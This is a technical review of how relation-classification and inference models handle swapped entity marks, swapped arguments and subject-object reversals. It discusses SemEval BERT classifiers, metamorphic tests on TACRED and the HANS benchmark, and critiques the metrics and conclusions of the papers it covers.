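The classifier that always gives the opposite direction has a PPR of 0, even though its answer flips whenever the tester swaps the marks. It has only reversed the names of the two directions, as if Cause-Effect(e1,e2) meant that e2 is the cause. None of the three metrics distinguishes this error from ignorance of direction. The remedy is different, though, because swapping the two labels in the output would raise the classifier's PPR from 0 to 1.

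A program could easily make this mix-up by reading the list of 19 labels one place off in each pair. People confuse the convention too. Lyu and colleagues discuss a test sentence in which a train crash "was caused by terrorist attack", with crash as e1 and attack as e2, and report its label as Cause-Effect(e1,e2). By the convention in the earthquake example, the label should be Cause-Effect(e2,e1), so either the paper or the dataset has the direction backwards.

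Separately counting the pairs that are flipped but wrong solves the problem. A pair is flipped if the classifier names the same relation in both sets but in opposite directions. The correct label also changes direction between A and B, so a flipped pair is either right in both sets, and counted in PPR, or wrong in both. The share of pairs that are flipped but wrong is 1 for the classifier that always gives the opposite direction, about 0.25 for the coin-toss classifier, and 0 for the other four in the table.

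The value for the coin shows that guessing can produce a moderate number of flipped-but-wrong pairs. But a coin also repeats its answer in half of the pairs, whereas a classifier with the names reversed never does. The tester can tell the two apart by reporting repeated answers alongside flipped ones.

The official scorer has a column for sentences where the classifier chose the right relation but the wrong direction. The sample run in *A Pytorch Implementation of BERT-based Relation Classification* has 12 such errors in 2,717 sentences. Running the scorer on B as well would give a second total, but the two totals would not be enough to distinguish the coin from the program that always answers (e1,e2), since both make about five such errors on each set of ten. Only a comparison within pairs shows that the coin changes its answers at random and the program never changes them.

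Flipped-but-wrong pairs can also come from confusing two relations. In the sample run, the model classified seven Content-Container(e1,e2) sentences as Entity-Destination(e1,e2). If it answered Entity-Destination(e2,e1) after the exchange, it would have followed the roles while getting the relation wrong. It makes sense to count these pairs separately from those with the right relation and the wrong direction, because renaming the directions would not fix them.

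Two classifiers can have identical scores on all three metrics but differ enough in how often they follow the exchange to change how we assess them. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on 100 pairs. Each gets 60 pairs right in both sets, 10 right only in A, 10 right only in B, and 20 wrong in both. In the 20 pairs it gets right in only one set, each classifier gives the same answer both times. Each has a PD of 0, a PPR of 0.6 and a PIR of 10/70, or 0.14. In the 20 pairs they get wrong in both sets, the first classifier mistakes one relation for another but reverses the direction every time, while the second switches between unrelated labels. The first therefore follows the exchange in 80 pairs and the second in 60.

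To count flipped pairs, a tester needs only a list of which labels reverse each other, and unlabelled sentences whose relation is known to be asymmetric. The tester can then report the share of pairs that fail to flip, known as a violation rate.

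## How BERT classifiers did when the entity marks were reversed

Lyu and colleagues ran their test mainly on classifiers built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a very large body of text. Researchers adapt it to a task by training it further on labelled examples. For each token in a sentence, BERT computes a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. BERT also adds a special token at the start of the input, and many classifiers use that token's vector as a summary of the whole sentence.

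Three of the classifiers take the same kind of input, a sentence with extra tokens that mark e1 and e2. They choose a label from different vectors:

- EM-C uses only the sentence vector.
- EM-ES uses the vectors of the two tokens that open e1 and e2, joined end to end.
- R-BERT uses the sentence vector together with an average vector for the words of each entity.

EM-C and EM-ES are two of the six designs in *Matching the Blanks* (Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019). R-BERT comes from *Enriching Pre-trained Language Model with Entity Information for Relation Classification* (Wu and He, 2019). The marks were there to locate the entities. Baldini Soares and colleagues also tried BERT without marks, and pointed out that the input then doesn't show which two entities are in question if a sentence mentions more than two.

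### The scores

Lyu and colleagues trained each classifier on the 8,000 SemEval training sentences with their original marks, using both the base (smaller) and large versions of BERT. They then tested it on the ordinary test set (A) and on the copy with the marks exchanged (B). The table also includes EMR-C, their own variant of EM-C, and C-GCN, a network that uses a sentence's dependency tree instead of BERT. The columns for A and B give macro-F1, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

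| Classifier | A | B | PPR | PIR | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-C, base | 81.27 | 7.66 | 3.27 | 79.03 | 73.61 |
| EM-C, large | 89.00 | 15.96 | 12.95 | 65.77 | 73.04 |
| EM-ES, base | 86.46 | 40.38 | 33.94 | 18.17 | 46.08 |
| EM-ES, large | 89.23 | 61.39 | 57.36 | 5.75 | 27.84 |
| R-BERT, base | 86.81 | 46.38 | 42.33 | 8.66 | 40.43 |
| R-BERT, large | 89.13 | 62.11 | 59.21 | 5.70 | 27.02 |
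| EMR-C, base | 77.32 | 23.59 | 22.45 | 35.31 | 53.73 |
| EMR-C, large | 84.02 | 46.10 | 39.20 | 8.39 | 37.92 |
| C-GCN | 84.79 | 25.15 | 24.17 | 3.20 | 59.64 |

The large versions of EM-C, EM-ES and R-BERT are within a quarter of a point of each other on A, but their PPR ranges from about 13% to 59%. The paper's main finding, which holds up, is that three classifiers with almost the same score on an ordinary test behave very differently when someone exchanges the marks. EM-ES and R-BERT score 89.2 and 89.25 on A in their original papers, almost exactly what Lyu and colleagues got, so poor copies of the published systems don't explain the low scores on B.

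EM-C base classifies both versions correctly in only 74 of the 2,263 pairs. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it "can hardly recognize the directionality of relations", and suggest this is because its design makes no explicit use of the entities. They also conclude that a larger BERT recognises direction better, and that R-BERT's sentence vector helps when BERT is small.

The last two conclusions are less certain than the main finding. All the models trained for five passes through the data, but the base models used batches of 100 sentences and the large ones used batches of 20. The large models therefore updated their weights about 2,000 times and the base models only 400 times, so some of the benefit of size may come from the extra updates. Unlike EM-ES, R-BERT adds the sentence vector and averages over each entity's words, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.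 With the large BERT, R-BERT and EM-ES differ by less than a point on B.

### Where the answers went

PIR and PPR together show what a classifier answered on B for the pairs it got right on A. PIR is the share of these answers that stayed the same. The share that flipped correctly is PPR divided by the accuracy on A, and the rest changed to a third label. Lyu and colleagues do not report the accuracy on the 2,263 sentences with a named relation, so the estimates below use macro-F1 on A instead. This should change them by no more than a point or two.

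| Classifier | Same answer | Correct flip | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-C, base | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| EM-C, large | 66% | 15% | 20% |
| EM-ES, large | 6% | 64% | 30% |
| R-BERT, large | 6% | 66% | 28% |
| C-GCN | 3% | 29% | 68% |

C-GCN has the lowest, and so on its face the best, PIR of any classifier trained in the ordinary way, but its PPR is only 24.17%. Exchanging the marks nearly always changed its answer, usually to a wrong one. For about two-thirds of the pairs it got right on A, it gave neither direction of the correct relation on B. Lyu and colleagues call it weak at recognising direction because of its PD and PPR, and do not comment on its PIR.

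They also do not report which labels C-GCN chose instead. If it mostly chose Other, the mistake would be understandable. In their 2009 description of the task, Hendrickx and colleagues wrote that two nouns related in one direction count as Other in the opposite direction, which is why they asked contestants for the most informative order. But the labels they released can name a relation in either direction, so Other is wrong for all 2,263 of these pairs in B.

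Even the best of these classifiers changed more than a quarter of their correct answers to a third label. Part of the reason may be that some labels common in B, above all Entity-Destination(e2,e1), were probably rare in training. A classifier that never gives this label would have an F1 of almost 0 for Entity-Destination on B. Since macro-F1 is an average over nine relations, that alone would lower it by about 10 points, more than a third of the drop for EM-ES large. Scores for each relation would show how much of the drop comes from rare labels, but the paper gives only totals.

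### Giving the classifier the name of the relation

Lyu and colleagues thought that the text of a label could help a classifier, since a label such as "Cause Effect e1 e2" gives both the relation and its direction. Their classifier, EMR-C, takes a marked sentence and a label in this form and estimates the probability that the label is right. To classify a sentence, it does this for every candidate label and returns the most probable one.

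For training, Lyu and colleagues paired each sentence once with its correct label and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. EMR-C did worse than EM-C on A, by 4 points with the base model and 5 with the large one. It did much better on B, where the large model's score rose from 15.96 to 46.10. They take this as evidence that the text of the label helps with direction, but still advise against the method because it is roundabout and doubles the number of training examples.

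EMR-C and EM-C differ in more than the text of the label, because EMR-C also makes yes-or-no decisions and trains on wrong labels. If the program drew the wrong labels evenly from the 18 available, about one in 18 sentences with a named relation appeared with that relation in the wrong direction. EM-C's training included no such explicit contrast. Training EMR-C with arbitrary codes instead of relation names, while keeping "e1 e2" and "e2 e1", would show whether the names matter.

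### Training on both orders

The other remedy was to add a reversed copy of every training sentence, with its label flipped, for a total of 16,000 examples. Lyu and colleagues add an M (for merged) to the names of classifiers trained this way.

| Classifier | A | B | PPR | PIR | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-C-M, base | 87.85 | 87.58 | 87.72 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| EM-C-M, large | 89.50 | 89.53 | 90.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
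| R-BERT-M, large | 89.87 | 89.92 | 90.59 | 0 | 0.05 |
| EM-ES-M, large | 90.48 | 90.21 | 91.43 | 0 | 0.27 |

EM-C base got both answers right on 1,985 pairs, up from 74. Of the pairs it got right on A, it repeated its answer on B for only about five, and the large EM-ES and R-BERT repeated none. Most of the remaining errors must therefore be about which relation holds.

PD for EM-C base fell by 73.34 points, from 73.61 to 0.27. The paper's text gives the fall as 78.76 points because it starts from 79.03, which is the classifier's PIR. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion.

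Scores on the ordinary test set also improved. EM-ES large rose from 89.23 to 90.48, which Lyu and colleagues reported as the best published result on SemEval at the time. The previous best in their comparison was 89.5, for a version of EM-ES with additional pretraining. The other two large models gained less, 0.50 for EM-C and 0.74 for R-BERT.

EM-C base gained far more, 6.58 points, but the gain may have little to do with direction. Doubling the data while keeping the same batch size and number of passes also doubled the model's updates, from 400 to 800. It had previously scored about 5 points below EM-ES and R-BERT of the same size, so it may have needed more training. Training for ten passes on the original 8,000 sentences would have been a useful control.

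The results of paired training are also evidence against the paper's explanation of why EM-C failed. EM-C-M has the same design as EM-C and still chooses its label from the sentence vector alone, yet the large version scores 89.53 on B. A classifier of this design can therefore learn which mark is on which noun, and EM-C did not learn this because its training did not require it.

### What the marks conveyed in training

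EM-C did distinguish the two directions on A, using evidence about direction in the individual sentences. A program that recognised every relation perfectly but always gave its more common direction would have a macro-F1 of about 75 on A and 25 on B. EM-C base scored higher on A, at 81.27, even though it must also have mistaken some relations for others, and EM-C large scored 89.00.

The scores on B support this. EM-C base scores only 7.66 because in most cases it repeats the answer that was right before the marks moved. A program that recognized relations perfectly but had no information about direction would score much higher, around 25, or around 50 if it chose the direction by tossing a coin. Hendrickx and colleagues give a score of 6 for random guessing, so the 7.66 could be mistaken for guessing.

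That answer can come from the wording, such as "caused by" in the sentence about the burst. *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compares this sentence with another from the dataset, "The war resulted in other collateral imperial conquests as well", where "war" is e1 and the label is Cause-Effect(e1,e2). In both sentences e1 is the earlier noun, and the wording shows the direction.

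By the same convention, the paper also mislabels the train crash "caused by terrorist attack" as Cause-Effect(e1,e2), in both a figure's caption and the discussion of that figure. The label should almost certainly be Cause-Effect(e2,e1). In a copy of SemEval on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, a disruption "caused by" a strike and an injury "caused by" a heart attack both have that label. Even if Lyu and colleagues had swapped the names of the two directions throughout their data, the scores would be the same, because the training and test labels would still agree.

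If e1 is always the earlier noun, a classifier can learn nothing during training from the difference between the marks that it couldn't learn from word order. All the evidence is consistent with e1 always coming first. Yu and Jiang describe the task this way, and e1 comes first in all 24 sentences sampled from the Hugging Face copy. *A Data-driven Approach for Noise Reduction in Distantly Supervised Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2020) also notes that Wu and He gave each relation two labels, one per direction, while always marking the entities in sentence order. A short script could check all 10,717 sentences.

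The organisers of the 2010 contest intended each mark to give a noun a name that the label could refer to, without indicating whether the noun was the cause or the effect. Contestants in an earlier contest had received the order of the arguments with each example, but in 2010, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, they had to work out which noun filled which role.

A classifier could learn from such data that e1 in a label means the noun with the e1 mark, or that it means the earlier noun. Both rules give the right answer for every training sentence and every sentence in A, so neither the training nor the ordinary score favours one. The rules give different answers only when the marks are reversed, as in B, and EM-C's answers there mostly follow the second rule.

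A few lines of code would correct this without retraining. Before each sentence reaches EM-C, a program could put the e1 marks on the earlier noun, and if it had to swap the marks to do so, it would then flip the label EM-C predicts. Every sentence in B would then reach EM-C in the same form as in A. The large model's score on B would rise from 15.96 to 89.00, its PIR would be 0 and its PPR would equal its accuracy on A. The program contains no information about causes or containers, so EM-C must already be extracting almost everything about direction that B requires. Lyu and colleagues are right that EM-C does not take account of the order of the marks, but their broader claim that it hardly recognises direction does not follow.

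EM-ES and R-BERT trained on the same data, so the data doesn't explain their better scores on B. Their design may make the first rule easier to learn. Both have a fixed place for e1's vector and another for e2's. BERT computes these vectors from the whole sentence, so the vector for "pressure" in the burst sentence can encode that the pressure caused something. When a tester exchanges the marks, this vector moves from e2's place to e1's. If the final layer has learned that a cause in e1's place means Cause-Effect(e1,e2), it gives the right answer even without reversed marks in its training data. EM-C has no such places, so the exchange can affect its answer only through the sentence vector.

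On this account, the results for EM-ES and R-BERT show that their design usefully carries over, in part, to an input format absent from the training data. They do not show that these classifiers are better than EM-C at working out from a sentence what caused what. On A, where that ability matters, the large versions of all three score about 89.

How much the failure on B matters depends on how someone uses the classifier. Inputs like those in B never occur if a program always marks the earlier of two nouns in a text as e1, but they occur regularly if it takes pairs from a database and marks them in the database's order. *A Data-driven Approach for Noise Reduction in Distantly Supervised Biomedical Relation Extraction* uses the database's order on purpose. The database already gives the direction there, so the classifier only has to name the relation.

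### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Lyu and colleagues tested only exchanged marks. Rewording the sentences while leaving e1 on the earlier noun would test whether EM-C can follow direction in the format it was trained on. For example, the crash sentence could become "a terrorist attack caused the deadly train crash", with "attack" as e1. The correct label would then change from Cause-Effect(e2,e1) to Cause-Effect(e1,e2). If EM-C labels both versions correctly, its errors on B come from the exchanged marks. If it gives the reworded sentence the same label as the original, Lyu and colleagues' interpretation gains support.

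Attacks cause crashes more often than crashes cause attacks, so a classifier could get both sentences in this version right from the nouns and their order, without using the grammar. A stricter test would keep the nouns, their order and the marks the same and change only the verb, from "the disruption was caused by the strike" to "the disruption caused the strike". The label flips, and either event could plausibly cause the other. The tester would need to write or check such sentences by hand, and should choose relations with plenty of training examples in both directions, so Entity-Destination would be a poor choice.

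Two changes to the training would further test the explanation. The first is to mark both entities with the same tokens. If the difference between the marks contributed nothing, EM-C's score on A should stay near 89. The second is to choose at random which noun is e1 in each training sentence, and flip the label where necessary. Paired training changed both the order and the amount of data, but this would keep the number of examples at 8,000 and the number of updates unchanged, so any improvement on B would come from the varied order alone.

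After paired training, sentences with reversed marks are as familiar to the classifier as ordinary ones, so B is an ordinary test set. A high PPR then shows that the classifier handles both formats for the nine relations it practised on. It could have learned one general rule about what the marks mean, or a separate rule for each relation. A researcher could find out which by adding reversed copies for eight of the relations to the training data and testing on reversed examples of the ninth, leaving out each relation in turn. A classifier that has learned the general rule should also flip its answers for the relation it has seen in only one order.

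If reversed marks occur in training with only eight relations, they become evidence against the ninth, much as reversed copies may have become evidence against Other in the 2016 experiments, where only the named relations had them. The classifier might then avoid the ninth relation's labels even though it has learned what the marks mean. Scoring only the relative probabilities of that relation's two directions would get around this. If Cause-Effect is left out, the researcher would check whether Cause-Effect(e1,e2) becomes more probable than Cause-Effect(e2,e1) when the e1 mark moves to the cause, whichever label is most probable overall.

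## Swapping entities without gold labels: metamorphic tests on TACRED

Lyu and colleagues could score their reversed sentences only because annotators had already labelled the originals. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, doesn't need labels. A tester runs a program on an input and on a transformed copy, then checks whether the two outputs are related as the transformation requires. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, illustrate this with a function that squares numbers. The tester knows that 1,234.5 and −1,234.5 have the same square without knowing what that square is. If the program returns different values for them, at least one is wrong.

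The technical name for such a rule is a metamorphic relation, which has nothing to do with relations like father and sibling. Its general form is

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the program, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input. Whenever Rᵢ holds between the inputs, Rₒ must hold between the outputs.

### Two rules for swapped entities

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Relation Extraction Models*, wrote eight rules for relation classifiers and applied them to sentences from TACRED. Six of the rules replace an entity or combine two pairs of entities. The other two swap head and tail and leave the sentence alone:

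- If the relation is symmetric, the label must stay the same. "Lily is Mary's sister" gives per:siblings in either order.
- If the relation is antisymmetric (their word for asymmetric), the label must become the opposite. For "John is Mary's father", the label is per:children with John as head and per:parents with Mary as head.

The tests covered three models. BERT-EM with MTB is EM-ES with additional pretraining. LUKE is a language model that treats words and entities as separate tokens. NCB trains several copies of a BERT network together so that they are less likely to fit wrong labels, and it replaces the two names in each sentence with their entity types. Each model was tested on an average of 2,731 symmetric and 7,584 antisymmetric groups. A group is one source input and its swapped follow-up, and the violation rate is the share of groups in which the model's predictions break the rule.

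| Model | F1 on TACRED | Violations, symmetric | Violations, antisymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-EM with MTB | 71.5 | 10.5% | 20.4% |
| LUKE | 72.7 | 5.5% | 17.7% |
| NCB | 73.0 | 9.2% | 26.0% |

NCB has the highest F1 but the worst result on antisymmetric relations. If the rule is right, each violation means at least one of the two answers is wrong, so a tester can conclude without any labels that at least 8.8% of LUKE's answers in the antisymmetric groups are wrong.

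These models handle the swap much better than most of the SemEval classifiers did. One reason may be that in TACRED the subject can come after the object. Stoica and colleagues give an example about the "attorney Sarah Kunstler", in which Kunstler is the subject and the object is an earlier word that gives her occupation as a filmmaker. A model trained on such data cannot equate the subject with the earlier entity, as EM-C apparently did with e1.

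The models are less comparable than they appear in the table. Each model's own answer to the source input determines which rule applies, and a pair that it labels no_relation is tested under neither. The three models were therefore tested on different sets of pairs, and a model that often predicts no_relation could avoid many of the difficult ones.

Many source inputs must also come from data that the developers used for training or tuning. The two swap rules need 10,315 source inputs per model, all of which the model must label with a named relation. TACRED's test set has only 3,325 examples with a named relation, and a model with an F1 above 70 cannot predict three times that many. If a model memorised the original label during training, part of the violation rate may reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

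### Lynne and Jamie Lynn

LUKE made one of its errors on a sentence that mentions "Britney's mother Lynne, pregnant sister Jamie Lynn or brother Brian". It labeled the pair Lynne and Jamie Lynn per:parents. After the swap, it predicted per:siblings instead of the per:children that Sun and colleagues expected.

In TACRED, per:parents means that the object is a parent of the subject, so LUKE's original answer is right if Jamie Lynn is the head and Lynne is the tail. The sentence does not state this relation outright. A reader has to infer it from the facts that Lynne is Britney's mother and Jamie Lynn is Britney's sister. If Lynne is the head instead, the right answer is per:children.

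A model that ignored the order of the entities would have repeated per:parents. LUKE instead predicted a relation that the sentence states between Jamie Lynn and Britney. Its mistake may be less about direction than about matching each relation to the right pair of entities.

If the original pair had been in the other order, LUKE's source answer would have been per:siblings. That relation is symmetric, so the symmetric rule would have applied, and the change to per:parents would have violated it. The same two answers, right or wrong, can therefore violate either rule, depending on which order TACRED contains.

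### Consistent answers can both be wrong

If LUKE had answered per:siblings in both orders, it would have passed the symmetric rule with two wrong answers. It could also have answered per:children with Jamie Lynn as head and per:parents with Lynne as head. These answers satisfy the antisymmetric rule because they are opposites, but they wrongly make Jamie Lynn the parent and Lynne the child.

A pair therefore passes whether the model is right in both orders or wrong in both, whereas PPR counts only pairs it gets right in both. LUKE's pass rate on antisymmetric groups was 82.3%, so it got at most that share right in both orders. Finding the exact share would require labels.

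Cho and colleagues measured how often this kind of agreement hides an error. They ran 36 metamorphic rules on three language models across four tasks and checked the models' answers on the source inputs against existing labels. In about 27% of all groups, the rule held even though the source answer was wrong. The figure for relation extraction was 57%, but this is probably too high because the dataset often lists several relations for one input. They picked one at random as the label, so some answers counted as wrong were other correct relations.

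### What counts as the opposite

The opposite of per:parents is clearly per:children, and the Lynne example shows that changing the label was not enough to pass. But most TACRED relations have no converse among the labels. Sun and colleagues say they classified the relation types by hand, but they don't list the types they called antisymmetric or give a rule for those without a converse label.

The 7,584 antisymmetric groups seem to come partly from relations without an exact converse. If they came only from relations that have one, six of the 41 labels would have to supply about a third of the roughly 21,700 TACRED examples with a named relation, which seems too many.

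A swap rule for employment is a plausible addition, but it works in only one direction. *Label Verbalization and Entailment for Effective Zero- and Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2021) paraphrases per:employee_of as "{subj} is a member of {obj}", and describes the object of org:top_members/employees as a high-level member of the subject. A chief executive is also an employee, so swapping a company and its chief executive can turn org:top_members/employees into per:employee_of. A receptionist is an employee but not a top member, so when the company is the subject and the receptionist is the object, the right answer is no_relation. A rule that required org:top_members/employees would count that correct answer as a violation.

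For a relation such as per:city_of_birth, Sun and colleagues may have accepted no_relation as the opposite. If so, their violation rate would mix two different tasks, reversing a label and rejecting an impossible pair.

The result depends heavily on how they handled these cases. Suppose a quarter of the antisymmetric groups, about 1,900, have an exact converse. If all of LUKE's roughly 1,340 violations fell in that quarter, its violation rate on exact converses would be 71%. If all the violations fell in the other three quarters, that rate would be 0. A separate rate for each relation would show where the violations fall.

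### Symmetric relations as a control

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models are "more sensitive to the changes in entity order in antisymmetric relations", then restate this as a higher chance of failure. Their figures support the restatement, but failure isn't the same as sensitivity here. Swapping the entities in an antisymmetric relation should change the answer, so a model that keeps its answer fails the test.

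The following table gives the violation rates of some idealised classifiers, assuming that every asymmetric relation has a converse label.

| Classifier | Symmetric | Antisymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the relation and direction right | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores which entity is the head | 0% | 100% |
| Answers no_relation to every swapped input | 100% | 100% |
| Gets the relation right but every direction backwards | 0% | 0% |
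| Calls every related pair siblings | 0% | no groups |

The classifier that ignores the head is completely insensitive to order, yet it has the same gap between the two violation rates as the real models, in an extreme form. We therefore can't conclude from such a gap that models are more sensitive to order in antisymmetric relations.

The pass rates are better evidence. LUKE passed 82.3% of the antisymmetric groups, so its answer changed in at least that share of them, compared with 5.5% of the symmetric groups. By this measure, LUKE is more sensitive to entity order in antisymmetric relations than in symmetric ones, as it should be. It also gave the label change required by the antisymmetric rule more often than the other models did. On that rule it was therefore the most sensitive to order, although Sun and colleagues take its low violation rates as a sign that it is less sensitive than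 the others.

Symmetric relations are still useful as a control, because a model that answers no_relation to anything unfamiliar would break both rules. The symmetric rate roughly estimates how often a swap disrupts an answer even when the label should stay the same. Subtracting it from the antisymmetric rate leaves 9.9 points for BERT-EM with MTB, 12.2 for LUKE and 16.8 for NCB.

Those differences are only indicative, because the two sets contain different relations. For example, Sun and colleagues treat org:alternate_names as symmetric, and a model can often recognise an organisation's abbreviation next to its full name in either order. Comparing the sibling and spouse relations with the parent and child relations would be a closer match, since all four hold between people.

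Cho and colleagues reran both swap rules on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using longer texts and free-form answers. The violation rates were 6% for the symmetric rule and 80% for the antisymmetric one, close to what we would expect from a classifier that ignores which entity is the head. But each rule had exactly 2,165 groups, which suggests that the program did not separate symmetric relations from asymmetric ones. If so, some answers that were right to stay the same counted as violations of the antisymmetric rule.

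The question may also have been ambiguous. Cho and colleagues discuss the example "What is the relation between Charles I and Charles II?", where "son" and "successor" are both acceptable answers. In ordinary English, swapping the two names barely changes what this question means. If the models received questions like this, repeating "son" after the swap would not show that they had confused the father with the son.

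### What entity types give away

Sun and colleagues introduce relation classification with the sentence "Obama was born in Honolulu". Swapping the entities produces the claim that Honolulu was born in Obama. A model can reject this from the entity types alone, without reading the verb, so the swap is a poor test of whether the model knows the relation's direction.

The bias toward no_relation has the same effect. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (2024) reports that models trained on TACRED seem to default to that label when given an unexpected pair of entities.

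Stoica and colleagues count 27 combinations of subject and object type in TACRED. In 23 of them, the object has a type that a subject can never have. The other four are person–person, organisation–organisation, person–organisation and organisation–person. Only swaps between entities of the same type give the model no clue from the types. Swapping a person with an organisation also swaps their types, so the model could learn to answer per:employee_of when the subject is a person and org:top_members/employees when it is an organisation.

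There is good evidence that models rely heavily on entity types. In *Learning from Context or Names*, Peng, Gao and colleagues found that context matters most to relation classifiers, but that they also use entity names, mainly for type information. In one test, Sun and colleagues kept the sentence the same but changed the stated type of "US" from nationality to country, and NCB's prediction changed from per:origin to per:countries_of_residence.

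*Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two shortcuts that models can combine. One is to check whether the entity types fit a relation, and the other is to check whether the sentence mentions that relation between any entities. Together these give the right answer for "Steve Jobs was born in California in 1955". But if a sentence says that Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, they wrongly indicate that John was born in 1561, because the sentence mentions a birth, John is a person and 1561 is a date.

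A model using the combined shortcut would do well when the swapped entities have different types and badly when they have the same type. It would reject Honolulu as the subject of a birth, because the types no longer fit. But if a sentence says that Jack is the father of Jackson, it would accept per:parents in both orders, since the sentence mentions a parent and both entities are people. A single violation rate for both kinds of swap would hide this difference.

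To measure the shortcut, Rosenman and colleagues ran a SpanBERT classifier on Wikipedia and looked for sentences where it assigned the same relation to two different entity pairs. They then labelled 10,844 pairs in 3,000 of these sentences by hand, marking whether the relation held. SpanBERT was right on 89.7% of the pairs where it held and 42.5% of those where it did not. The second score is low partly because the sentences were selected using SpanBERT's own suspicious answers. Three other classifiers, which were not used to select the sentences, scored between 70.0% and 84.2% on pairs where the relation held and between 62.9% and 65.3% on the rest.

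The dataset seems to contain a reversal test, although it was not designed as one. Each relation has 100 sentences. Each of the eight relations between entities of the same type has exactly 600 labelled pairs, or six per sentence, which is the number of ordered pairs that three entities can form. One of the published examples, about a married couple and Norman Mailer, also has six versions. For per:parents, 142 pairs are true and 458 are false. If every pair occurs in both orders, 142 of the false pairs are the true ones reversed. Scoring those separately would test direction with hand-made labels, natural sentences and no clue from the entity types.

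Rosenman and colleagues also tried models trained to answer questions. To check whether Mark founded FB, they asked who founded FB and what Mark founded, and accepted the relation if either answer was right. With this method SpanBERT scored 78.7% on false pairs, up from 42.5%. They conclude that such models attend more to the link between an event and its participants.

That improvement may not extend to direction. For per:parents, the published questions are "Who are the parents of e1?" and "Who are the parents of e2?". Suppose Jack is Jackson's father, and the method is testing the false claim that Jackson is Jack's parent, with Jack as e1 and Jackson as e2. Asked for the parents of e2, the model correctly answers Jack. This matches e1, so the method accepts the false claim. The questions for per:children and org:parents have the same flaw. If Rosenman and colleagues used the questions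 as printed, a model that answered every one correctly would still fail on the reversed pairs.

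## Swapped subjects and objects, and swapped premises, in inference classifiers

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Most datasets have three labels: entailment, contradiction (the premise rules out the hypothesis) and neutral (the premise leaves it open). A tester can swap the subject and object within a sentence, or swap the premise and hypothesis. Both tests use ordinary text without entity marks, so a classifier can't fail them because the marks are in an unfamiliar order, as EM-C probably did on SemEval.

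### Two nouns trade places

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, took premises from SNLI, a large inference dataset, and made each hypothesis by swapping the premise's subject and object. They counted contradiction as the right answer for all 971 pairs. They tested seven classifiers trained on SNLI, which scored between 85.0% and 88.3% on its ordinary development data. On the swapped pairs, the classifiers answered entailment between 84.9% and 99.7% of the time and contradiction at most 5.5%. People who judged a sample of 100 pairs chose contradiction for 84%, neutral for 14% and entailment for 2%.

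The people who chose neutral had a good reason, since "The lawyer saw the actor" doesn't tell us whether the actor saw the lawyer. With a symmetric verb such as "met", entailment is the right label.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) avoided the first problem by treating contradiction and neutral as a single answer, non-entailment. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. One template swaps the subject and object, pairing the premise "The senators mentioned the artist" with the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators". They chose the vocabulary so that the hypotheses stay plausible. Otherwise a classifier could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it with the premise.

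After training on MNLI, an inference dataset that covers several genres, BERT was right on 84% of the ordinary MNLI test and on none of the subject–object swaps. Of three older networks trained on the same data, two also scored 0% on the swaps, and the third, which receives a parse tree with each sentence, scored 3%.

HANS also has pairs in which the nouns swap places but the meaning stays the same, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT got all of these right. In a third kind of pair, the nouns stay in the same order but their roles change, so "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". BERT got none of these right. A program that always answered "entailment" would get the same scores on all three kinds of pair.

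The test isn't trivial for people. Paid online participants averaged 76% on a sample from the whole of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the participants did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, while the classifiers made nearly all their errors on non-entailed pairs.

### Why shared words lead to "entailment"

The Decomposable Attention model, one of the older networks, receives no information about word order. It therefore cannot distinguish a premise from a copy with the nouns swapped, and every sentence entails itself. Of Nie and colleagues' seven classifiers, it had the highest rate of entailment answers, 99.7%.

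BERT does receive the word order, so its failure needs another explanation, which McCoy and colleagues looked for in the MNLI training data. In some training pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. Predicting entailment whenever the words overlap completely is therefore right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a classifier can handle them with a second simple rule about negation.

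That leaves 128 of the 392,702 pairs from which the classifier could learn that word order matters. In at least one of them, the hypothesis reverses the relation in the premise. The premise states that a subcategory of accuracy is consistency, and the hypothesis states that accuracy is a subcategory of consistency.

The people who wrote the hypotheses probably caused this imbalance. They had to write a sentence that a given premise entails, and reusing the premise's words is an easy way to do that.

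Following the overlap rule doesn't lower scores on the ordinary tests much either. Nie and colleagues retrained one of their classifiers, ESIM, on SNLI sentences with the words in random order, then tested it on normal sentences. Its accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%.

### Adding swapped sentences to the training data

If the training data is the problem, adding swapped sentences should help. Nie and colleagues added 20,000 swapped pairs to each pass through the data, and ESIM's accuracy on new swaps rose from 2.1% to 99.1%. On pairs in which an adjective moves from one noun to another, where the right answer is neutral, accuracy rose only from 4.8% to 6.5%, while the share wrongly labelled contradiction rose from 9.6% to 26.9%. They concluded that the training did not generalise and led to overfitting.

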